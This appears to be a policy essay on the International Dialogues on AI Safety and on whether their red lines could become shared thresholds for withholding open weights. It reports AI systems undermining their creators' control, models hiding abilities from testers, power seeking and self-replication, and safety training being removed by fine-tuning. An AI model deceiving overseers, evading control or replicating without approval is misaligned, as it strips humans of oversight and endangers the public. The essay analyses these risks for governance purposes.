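# Chinese and Western scientists' red lines for AI, and whether they could become shared thresholds for withholding model weights

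## What are these dialogues, and what would a shared release threshold be?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of senior AI scientists from China and the West, along with some specialists in law and foreign policy. The participants discuss the most dangerous things advanced AI might do and sign a joint statement. The first meeting took place in October 2023 and the fifth in April 2026. At the second, in Beijing, the participants agreed on a list of "red lines", which are abilities and behaviours that no AI system should have or show, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone design a weapon of mass destruction.

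The statements are not legally binding, but governments could use the red lines as the basis for a law on publishing model weights. Several leading developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A government could require developers to test models before publication and withhold the weights of those that fail. This would have limited effect if only one country did it, because people there could still download models published elsewhere.

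### Official and unofficial talks

Foreign-policy specialists sort talks between countries into tracks. Track one talks are official talks between governments, and track two talks are between experts who don't represent a government. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from NTI, a Washington non-profit that hosts such meetings on nuclear and biological risks, also describes track 1.5 talks, where officials and outside experts meet less formally.

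Only track one can produce a commitment. A government delegation can agree that its country will test models or withhold some, and the other side can complain if it doesn't. But delegates arrive with instructions, and the talks tend to stop when relations worsen. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, as Meaghan Tobin reported in the *New York Times* that September. They held no second round for the next two years, during which IDAIS met three times.

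Unlike officials, track-two participants can meet when they like and float what they like, but they cannot promise anything on anyone's behalf. An article in Canadian Government Executive, which shares an author with the book *Track Two Diplomacy: In Theory and Practice*, argues that it was a mistake to put "diplomacy" in the name, because participants do not represent a state and should not act as if they did. If a government had sent them with instructions, the meeting would be a backchannel, which is official diplomacy done quietly. Track-two participants can work out options that no delegation has proposed, learn where the other side's real limits lie, and argue for the result at home. Officials may well ignore them. Bureaucracies are wary of outside ideas, partly because they complicate officials' lives.

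Organisers who want influence therefore invite people whom officials already trust, such as retired ambassadors. This creates a problem known in the track-two literature as the "autonomy dilemma". Better-connected participants can get their ideas into government more easily, but they are less likely to have ideas that government hasn't already had.

The dilemma affects Chinese and American participants unequally. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers published in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than American ones. Those ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, and they affect how foreigners interpret their words. A Chinese signature is probably somewhat better evidence of what Beijing would tolerate than an American one is of Washington's view,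 but somewhat weaker evidence of what the signatory privately thinks.

Another unofficial channel besides IDAIS is a strictly bilateral US–China track-two dialogue on AI and national security, in which Brookings, a Washington think tank, takes part. IDAIS also includes participants from other countries, which Guest and colleagues saw as an advantage because it makes participants less likely to treat the meeting as a contest between two powers.

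### Who meets, and who pays

Four scientists started the series. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) lists informing intergovernmental processes among the purposes of the first meeting. Consistent with that purpose, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) announced the statement to the press on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit.

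FAR.AI, an American AI safety research non-profit, organised that first meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. The team behind the meeting became the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The Forum began as a project under FAR.AI's legal umbrella and, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), has since become an independent non-profit. Its head, Fynn Heide, is the third author of the organisers' guide.

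The money comes from philanthropy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund records $500,000 in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Good Ventures, an American foundation, lists two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513, for its policy work in general, made on the recommendation of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The organisers say they take no money from corporate AI labs. A suspicious official in Beijing could still object that all of these donors are Western, and one in Washington could object to the Chinese institutions that co-hosted the Shanghai meeting. Organisers of track-two dialogues usually respond to such objections by disclosing their funders and refusing money with conditions attached.

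Nineteen people signed the first statement in 2023, and only four of them worked at Chinese institutions. In Beijing five months later, more than half of the roughly two dozen signatories were Chinese. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists signatories from companies that a release rule would bind, though their signatures don't commit those companies to anything. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the red lines in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, signed in Shanghai.

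Some participants have close ties to government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, has signed several of the statements. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, signed in Shanghai, and an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. By NTI's definitions, a serving regulator's participation brings a meeting closer to track 1.5, but "track two" is the right label for IDAIS as a whole because nobody negotiates there for a government.

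Participants write the statement at the meeting. In London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the scientists and governance experts drafted and signed it over three days. In Beijing, they produced the statement during a first day of technical and policy discussion, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The organisers publish each text in English and Chinese with the names attached. Guest and colleagues argued that a public readout shows each side that the other side's experts are worried too, which weakens the excuse that the other side would not reciprocate safety measures.

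| Meeting | Place | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Joint action on extreme risks from AI |
| Beijing | Aman Summer Palace | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci | 5–8 September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai | Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems and human control |
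| London | Royal Society | 17–19 April 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Oxford dates come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The London dates come from Tsinghua University's Chinese-language notice *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which also reproduces the full statement.

### Open weights

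A trained AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which encode what it has learned and determine how it behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an app, or it can publish them, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model. A model whose weights are published is called an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. Withholding these makes little difference to the danger, because the weights are enough to run the model and repurpose it.

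Publishing model weights cannot be undone, as Özcan and colleagues point out. People copy the file and pass it on, the developer has no list of who holds it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the first IDAIS statement, the scientists called for red lines that, if crossed, would mandate the immediate shutdown of an AI system, including all its copies. Nobody could carry out such a shutdown once the weights were published, so any decision to withhold them has to come before release.

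Anyone who downloads a model's weights can avoid or remove the developer's safeguards. Identity checks, request filters and monitoring for abuse by staff apply only when the model runs on the developer's servers, so someone with the weights can do without them. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but those refusals are part of the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of their own choosing, until it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and they cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless. The signatories in London called the safeguards inside current models, particularly open-weight ones, "fragile and routinely bypassed".

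Users also trick closed models into misbehaving, but the company can then fix the fault, ban the user, or switch the model off. A licence can't replace these controls. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway.

Withholding weights prevents some beneficial uses of AI. With the weights, a university lab can study how a model works internally, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a start-up in Nairobi can adapt one to Swahili without asking permission. By July 2025, Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, hosted more than 200,000 that generate text. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

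The monetary value of all this is less clear. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they drew on related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That figure is for ordinary software, so it is at best a guess for AI. Still, a rule that withheld many harmless models to stop one dangerous one would be a bad rule, and it would most hurt people who cannot afford to build their own.

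### From a red line to a release threshold

A red line is an outcome that scientists in both China and the West agree AI must never cause. Agreeing on one doesn't help a developer decide what to do with a particular model. A capability threshold is a measured level of capability that triggers a duty, such as further testing or added safeguards, but a model that reaches it can still be released. A release threshold is a higher level at which the developer must withhold the model's weights until its dangerous capabilities have been reduced. It becomes a *shared* release threshold when developers on both sides test their models and apply the same limit. Both sides have reason to do so because a dangerous model can cause the same harm wherever it was developed.

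For AI, the starting point is a text like IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists signed in Beijing. One of its red lines is that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The signatories did not specify how large an increase counts as substantial, which actors they meant, or what baseline to compare against. Other lines concern what a system does by itself. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise applies the term "red line" to both harmful uses by people and harmful autonomous behaviour. For autonomous behaviour, it is not even obvious what to measure.

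Some companies already have something like capability thresholds. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes several developers that tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models. This is reasonable when the company keeps the weights. When the weights are open, a determined user will remove the added safeguards first, so a threshold that triggers only more safeguards achieves much less. For open-weight models, crossing the threshold has to mean that the weights are released later or not at all.

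The closest real case involves a closed model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The case shows that a dangerous ability can lead a developer to restrict a release. But Anthropic made this choice only for its own model, and because it kept the weights, it could widen access later if it judged that safe. Nothing obliged a competitor to do the same. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to open a model's weights, so one developer can publish a model after minimal testing even if another has judged an equally capable model too dangerous to publish.

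Neither government has an obvious reason to go first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, told Tobin in 2024 that both countries fear the other will "zoom ahead" if they slow down for safety. One advantage of the scientists' red lines is that people from both countries wrote them, so neither government would have to accept the other's text. Can a statement that scientists signed become a measured threshold for withholding weights, and can two rival states adopt it at the same time?

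## What did the scientists agree on between 2023 and 2025?

Over their first four meetings, the scientists asked governments to set red lines, then wrote five of their own, then turned to what a developer should have to prove before deploying a model. Their statements are short lists of recommendations, mainly to governments, and the signatories left most of the terms undefined.

### Shutting down every copy

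When the scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, they wrote that people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing models, and that models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. Most of their requests, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in English and Chinese, were meant to help governments see what developers were doing. Governments would monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and make the developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits of their security and safety. Developers would also have to predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after deployment. This is a good test of whether a developer understands its model, because one that doesn't will get the predictions wrong.

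The signatories also wanted mandatory registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, "including open-source copies and derivatives". A hospital that ran a sufficiently capable downloaded model would have to register it, and so would every company that had fine-tuned its own version. Governments would then know where many of the copies were, although someone planning an attack would be unlikely to register.

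The Oxford text contains no red lines. Its signatories asked governments to define some and to ensure that any system that crossed one would be terminated immediately, "including all copies". They didn't mention that this is impossible once the weights are public, although they had mentioned open-source copies one paragraph earlier. They also asked governments to "instantiate and preserve" the capacity for shutdown. It is hard to see how anyone could preserve it without keeping the weights of potentially dangerous models off the internet, but the signatories didn't draw that conclusion.

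They also wanted a check before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. Developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. Stuart Russell said more bluntly in the press release that developers who can't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

The Chinese version is firmer than the English one. It says developers must obtain regulators' approval by proving that their systems will not cross the lines, which sounds much like a licensing requirement. It also says that AI will pose an existential risk in the coming decades, where the English text says only that it "may". A translator may have made these choices without much thought, but an official in Beijing would still have read a somewhat tougher document than an official in Washington.

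### The five red lines

The scientists wrote the red lines five months later in Beijing. They said the list was not exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. The quotations in the table come from the statement IDAIS published in March 2024.

| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
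| Power seeking | "Take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "Substantially increase" people's ability to "design weapons of mass destruction", or "violate" the conventions against biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines |

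Each line has at least one necessary qualifier. Without "substantially", for example, the weapons line would rule out a search engine, which gives a weapons designer some help. But the signatories gave little guidance on what the qualifiers mean, so a regulator applying the lines would have to decide what each one means.

The signatories said the red line on replication or improvement covers an AI system making exact copies of itself and also creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". An AI system that trained its own successor would therefore cross it, unless a human had approved and helped. They did not specify which human. The obvious answer is the developer when a model runs only on the developer's servers, but for a published model it could be anyone who has downloaded it, including someone who wants it to spread.

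The "and" in "approval and assistance" is also a problem. Suppose a user tells a model to install itself on a second server, and the model does so without help. The user has approved the copying but not assisted with it. Read literally, the red line prohibits this, along with a good deal of harmless automation. But if approval alone is enough, the line doesn't cover copying that a malicious user approves.

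**Power seeking.** The word "unduly" in this red line exempts acceptable ways of gaining resources, such as a trading program making money for its owner or an AI agent renting more computing power because its task requires it. The signatories probably meant to rule out systems that take more than their task needs or their owner allows, but they didn't write down either standard.

The red line on power seeking also differs from those on replication, cyberattacks and deception because it concerns what a system does rather than what it is able to do. This makes it harder to use when deciding whether to withhold a model's weights. Testers can look for an ability before publication, but a published model's behavior depends partly on what other people later ask of it and how they retrain it.

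The red line on weapons doesn't quantify "substantially", and "design" covers only part of what someone needs to do to use a biological weapon. They also have to obtain materials, grow the organism and spread it, and a model could guide them through the laboratory work without improving the design. The reference to the two conventions may fill this gap, because those treaties also ban developing and producing such weapons. The signatories probably meant that no AI system should substantially increase people's ability to violate the conventions, but the sentence can also be read as forbidding the AI system itself to violate them, which makes little sense because only states are parties.

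The red line on cyberattacks covers only models that act "autonomously", so it leaves out a model that helps a human hacker, however much it helps. By the London meeting in April 2026, attackers with little skill had become one of the scientists' main worries. The line also requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" but sets no amount. Losses depend on the victim as much as on the model. The same intrusion might cost a corner shop a few hundred dollars and a bank many millions. A tester who watches a model break into a practice network can only guess how much a real attack would cost.

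**Deception.** The other four lines depend on this one, because a model that can hide an ability from its testers will pass every test for that ability. The wording helps by covering any system that consistently causes people to misunderstand it, so nobody has to determine whether the system intended to deceive them. But "consistently" is a weak point, because a model that fools its testers only occasionally doesn't cross the line, even though fooling them once, just before its weights are published, would be enough to do permanent damage.

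The signatories knew that the red lines were not yet tests, and they asked researchers to work out how to apply them in practice before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

People also tend to drop the qualifiers when they repeat the red lines. In the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists advocate prohibiting the development of systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators", or that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyberattacks. This summary omits "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes the later Venice statement at length and inserts much the same summary in square brackets. Anyone who read only the summary would think the scientists had agreed on a much stricter rule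 than they had.

### Who would enforce the lines

The Beijing signatories also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. First, they said, each country should immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Compute is a cruder measure, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so a government could learn about a model before it exists. Registration was meant to let governments see the most advanced AI within their borders and give them "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models".

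The signatories proposed using trade to stop countries from undercutting each other. Regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, an international audit would determine whether each country's rules met the global standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. A country with lax rules would therefore hurt its own AI companies. This might work well for companies that sell access to their models. It is weaker against a company that gives its weights away, because a free download doesn't pass through customs and brings in no revenue to lose. The penalty would affect only what else that company sells abroad.

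The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They suggested doing this through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also repeated a request from Oxford that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, was among the chief executives who heard the scientists present the red lines on the second day. According to the press release, senior Chinese officials at the same meeting "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". Their attendance is encouraging, but the organisers wrote the press release, and they did not name the officials or report any promises from them.

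Six months later, in Venice, the scientists returned to the question of enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes a Safety Assurance Framework for individual models. Developers of the most advanced models "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that none of their systems, in development or in use, will cross red lines like those from Beijing.

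1. Authorities set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that indicate a model may cross a red line or come close to one.
2. Developers test their models regularly, and independent auditors get enough access to staff, systems and records to check the results.
3. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing, so a university lab with a small model would have little to do.
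4. For a model above them, the developer has to submit a safety case, which is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or deployment.
5. After deployment, the developer or others keep monitoring the model. Automatic checks shut it down if someone operates it under conditions that the safety case did not cover.

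The signatories presented this as a way to build on and harmonise companies' voluntary commitments, such as responsible scaling policies, in which a developer writes down what it will do when its models reach certain capabilities. The main change is that the developer would no longer judge its own compliance.

Requiring a safety case is a demanding standard, and perhaps impossible to meet for now. Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases, but they generally know how their machines fail. The Venice signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of an AI model, and that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. If so, it's not clear how a developer could write a convincing safety case for a very advanced system, and a strict regulator would have to stop all such systems. A lenient regulator could avoid stopping them fairly easily,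 because developers "must" demonstrate safety but states only "could" require experts to approve the safety case first.

Open weights pose another difficulty, because the fifth step requires someone to control the model after deployment, which is no longer possible once the weights are published. A safety case for publishing weights would therefore have to hold without monitoring and even after users had removed the safeguards. The surest way to make that case is to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

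The scientists also proposed emergency preparedness agreements between states. An international body would bring together the countries' AI safety authorities, which would agree on registration, disclosure, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", presumably warning signs that trigger a pre-agreed response. The body would first get states to adopt a minimal set of measures. Over time it could set verification standards, with market access again as the incentive. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could pose global catastrophic risks, which goes well beyond controlling the release of such models.

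All of this depends on states being able to check each other's claims, so the signatories called for research on verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists so that no single country would control it. States could first use the methods at home to confirm developers' test results and check that promised safeguards were in place. Later, one state might check another's declarations about large training runs, using independent audits, software that records what was done, or mechanisms built into AI chips. The methods would have to protect privacy and security, since no state will let a rival inspect its best models freely. A rule about publishing weights would depend less on these methods than most rules would, because anyone can download a published model and test it, but a breach discovered that way could not be undone.

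The Venice statement relied on the Beijing list for the risks. Futurism, a technology news site, was therefore partly unfair to find it strong on what needs to be done but "relatively vague on what these exact risks are". But the statement also gives no number for any early-warning threshold, and without one a developer can't tell which of its models would need a safety case.

Policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, joined the scientists for the later part of the Venice meeting. In the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin claimed that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy. He would be in a position to know, but he co-founded the series and gave no examples.

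### Deception and control

When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they described loss of control as a present danger as well as a future one. They wrote that some existing AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave several examples. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identified this as the main change from the earlier statements, which had placed the risks largely in the future, and found much of the rest familiar. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

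The signatories made three requests. First, they asked developers for safety assurance, with rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. This request was the closest to the Venice statement. Second, they asked for more research into systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe afterwards with added safeguards. Third, they asked for what the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes as "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

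"Verifiable" is an improvement on the Beijing statement, whose signatories asked for an international audit of each country's regulations but did not require that the red lines themselves be checkable. The focus on *actions* has a drawback as well as a benefit. Concordia AI describes the Shanghai lines as behavioural, whereas most of the Beijing lines were about abilities. A behavioural line makes sense for a system that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can watch what it does and step in. But good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence when anyone can download the weights and train that behaviour away.

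It's also unclear how the Shanghai warning fits with the earlier statements. In Oxford the scientists had wanted any system that crossed a red line to be shut down at once, and in Beijing they had made deception one of the lines. By July 2025 they believed that some systems were already undermining their creators' control, yet none of their three requests was to shut those systems down. They may have thought that the behaviour was not "consistent" enough to count, or that it had appeared only in tests and done no harm. Either view would be reasonable. But if the scientists who drew a red line can't easily tell whether a system has crossed it, a regulator will struggle too.

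After the discussions, the scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, met separately with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a Politburo member, and with a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI points out that it isn't clear from the official accounts which risks were discussed at those two meetings.

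### Who signed, and what they left out about weights

The signatories carry a lot of scientific authority. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four statements, and Hinton signed every one from Beijing onwards. The later lists are longer, with about thirty names each in Venice and Shanghai, and include more people with links to industry. Nobody signed at Oxford as an employee of a leading commercial developer, but people from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Anthropic and StepFun signed later statements. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, also signed in Venice, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's xAI, signed in Shanghai.

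The lists IDAIS published for the four meetings include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The absence of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba matters most for a rule about weights, because they were among the most important publishers of open-weight models in those years. Even a non-binding signature would have shown that someone inside a company found the red lines acceptable, and it might have helped the drafters learn which wording that company could accept.

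The word "weights" does not appear in the Oxford, Beijing or Venice texts, and none of the three requests from Shanghai is to withhold them. Some of the scientists' proposals came close. In Oxford they wanted governments to register open-source copies of models, which would help a government locate some of the copies but wouldn't limit their number. In Beijing they wanted levers to "stem distribution" of dangerous models, and measures against the proliferation of the most dangerous technologies, while keeping broad access to the benefits. They did not specify whether a government should use those levers before a model is published or afterwards, when it could do little more than ask websites to take the file down.

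These texts would set a release threshold if publishing weights counted as deployment. It surely should, since it is the one kind of deployment that nobody can reverse. The Venice framework would then require a developer to submit a safety case before publishing any model above an early-warning threshold, and a state could block publication if independent experts rejected the safety case. But the signatories never wrote that publishing weights counts as deployment, so a developer who wanted to publish could argue that they meant only services running on a company's own servers.

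The scientists gave no reason for leaving out an explicit demand to withhold weights. Part of the reason may be that it could have lost them signatures, since open publication is popular among academics and some signatories worked for organisations that publish weights themselves, such as Zhipu. The demand may also have seemed less urgent in 2023 and 2024, when the scientists still thought most of the dangers lay ahead. By April 2026, in London, they were writing explicitly about the safeguards on open-weight models.

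## What did the 2026 London statement ask for on releases?

In London in April 2026, the scientists asked for capability thresholds that would delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities. They said such delays matter most for open weights. They also discussed biological weapons but proposed no release threshold for them.

Parts of this were already in the earlier statements. The Oxford text, which IDAIS (2023) published, had a capability threshold that covered open-source copies, but crossing it led only to registration. Under the Venice statement, crossing a threshold meant making a safety case before deployment, so a developer who couldn't make one would have had to wait. The London statement was the first to name delayed release as the consequence of crossing a threshold. It was also the first to apply that consequence explicitly to open weights, since the Venice signatories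 had not specified whether publishing weights counts as deployment.

### The cyber clause

The full text, which Tsinghua University published in both languages, recommends that governments and developers "jointly establish frontier cyber capability thresholds". Crossing one would "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and the delay would "create space for risk evaluation and remediation".

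Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into well-defended networks. Under this clause, the developer would test the model further and hold back its release. Under a separate recommendation, it would meanwhile give early access to "validated defenders", such as the people who maintain browsers and operating systems, so they could find and fix the flaws the model can exploit. The model would be just as capable when it came out, but it would have fewer flaws to exploit. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons ten days before the meeting began.

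A delay helps less when a model's weights are open. Many organisations install security updates late or never, and people can keep using a published model to find flaws in software written after the delay ends. The developer of a closed model can tighten access again if the release goes badly. The signatories wrote that delays are "not necessarily permanent", which allows for permanent ones.

The trigger is slightly circular, because a developer has to test a model to learn that it has crossed the threshold for testing. The signatories probably meant a quick check followed by a thorough one, as in Venice, where an early-warning threshold came first. It's also unclear whether the delay is automatic. The sentence on thresholds suggests it is, but the heading above it recommends delay only "where warranted".

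The word "frontier" could cause more trouble. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. If "frontier" means the best current models, an open-weight model could reach the level that had delayed a closed one and still escape the rule, because the best models would be more capable by then. A fixed level would avoid this, and closed models would usually cross it first, which would give defenders some warning.

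The word "jointly" means that governments should work with developers, but it doesn't clearly require the US and China to work together. The signatories said that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility for coordination. They also called arrangements between those jurisdictions "essential" for sharing information about threats, and they wanted governments to coordinate on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They did not ask governments to coordinate with each other on thresholds, so the US and China could both follow the clause's recommendation by passing laws with different release thresholds.

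"Jointly" also means that developers would help write the rule that binds them. They should be involved because they know their models best, but they have an interest in a high threshold.

The signatories wanted the thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They didn't define "legal compact", which could mean a treaty, a national law negotiated with industry, or a set of contracts between a government and its developers.

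The London statement asks for "domestic" testing capacity. This makes the proposal easier to accept, since neither government would have to give the other's testers access to its best models. But two national institutes could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. According to IDAIS, the scientists in Venice wanted states to work towards "mutual recognition" of their safety frameworks, but the London text has no equivalent.

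### The Chinese version

The English text is the original, and the Chinese is an official translation. They differ in several places.

| Subject | English original | Chinese translation, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| What states should do | "commit to prevention efforts" | commit to working together on prevention |
| Legal form of the thresholds | "a legal compact" | a legal contract (法律契约) |
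| What a delay is for | "risk evaluation and remediation" | risk assessment and the repair of vulnerabilities |
| The attackers | non-state actors "with minimal capacity" | non-state actors with extremely limited resources |
| Who counts as non-state | individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" | those acting without a government's authorisation |
| What is at stake | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

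The first difference makes the Chinese text more cooperative, but only in the general recommendation. In both versions, governments work with developers on thresholds. The difference in how they define a non-state actor could matter in practice. A private company that hacks for an intelligence agency is a non-governmental entity, so the English wording may cover it, but the Chinese wording doesn't because the company has a government's authorisation. I would not infer much about policy from these differences, since the figures in the last row are almost certainly a slip.

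### Biology

To guard against biological misuse, the signatories recommended that developers of closed models strengthen refusals, verify users' identities and monitor use. These safeguards don't work once the weights are public, so for open-weight models the signatories recommended filtering the training data.

Developers who filter the data remove material on dangerous pathogens before training, so that the model never learns it. Someone who downloads the model can't recover that knowledge by switching off a safeguard, and would have to teach it to the model. That takes data, so the signatories also wanted governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets. They conceded that filtering is not "a durable standalone solution" but hoped it would slow the spread of dangerous abilities while researchers develop something better.

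They also wrote that, until broader defences mature, only validated users should have access to "high-consequence" biological capabilities. Taken literally, this is stricter than the cyber clause, because nobody can check who downloads a published model, so a developer could not publish one with such capabilities at all. But the signatories didn't draw that conclusion, and they recommended only filtering and more research for open-weight models.

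The third proposal is modelled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. The signatories wanted similar tiers of oversight for AI, with the authorities getting early access to models that might offer a lot of uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from other tools. This would keep "consequential judgements" from being "left to developers alone". The signatories didn't define the tiers or say whether a model in the highest one could be published.

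The weaker rule for biology is hard to justify. The signatories thought the danger was developing on "a slower timeline", but they also reported that in two years AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A software company can fix a flaw in days, while vaccines and stockpiles take much longer. A delay may therefore achieve less in biology, but slow defences are a reason to hold a model back for longer.

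### From AI acting alone to people misusing it

The London statement sets no threshold for autonomous replication, the first of the 2024 red lines. Loss of control was the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, but in London the signatories mentioned it by name only near the end, as one of the later risks for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. They mentioned AI agents mostly because agents would let malicious people do more harm, faster.

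The obvious reason for the change is that the evidence on hacking had become much stronger. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic had announced that month that its Mythos models had an unprecedented ability to find software flaws. The signatories wrote that AI systems could already exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

Two rival states would also find it easier to agree on misuse by outsiders. A rule against self-improving AI would restrict research in each country's own laboratories, and each government would have to trust the other to stop as well. Under a rule that keeps dangerous weights from the public, both governments could still build stronger models and use them for espionage, while denying them to criminals and terrorists. Each country is also exposed to the other's carelessness, because a gang could use a model published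 in one to attack a hospital in the other.

Beijing had already endorsed the general aim in 2023, when the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational organised crime. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that leading developers and the British and American government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* identifies testing before release as the strongest point of agreement between the US and China, though the June 2026 American order it describes is voluntary and rejects mandatory licensing.

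A rule about publishing weights could serve both Chinese and Western interests and still put most of the burden on Chinese companies, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin points out. An official in Beijing might reasonably object that American companies would give up little, since they mostly keep their best models closed anyway.

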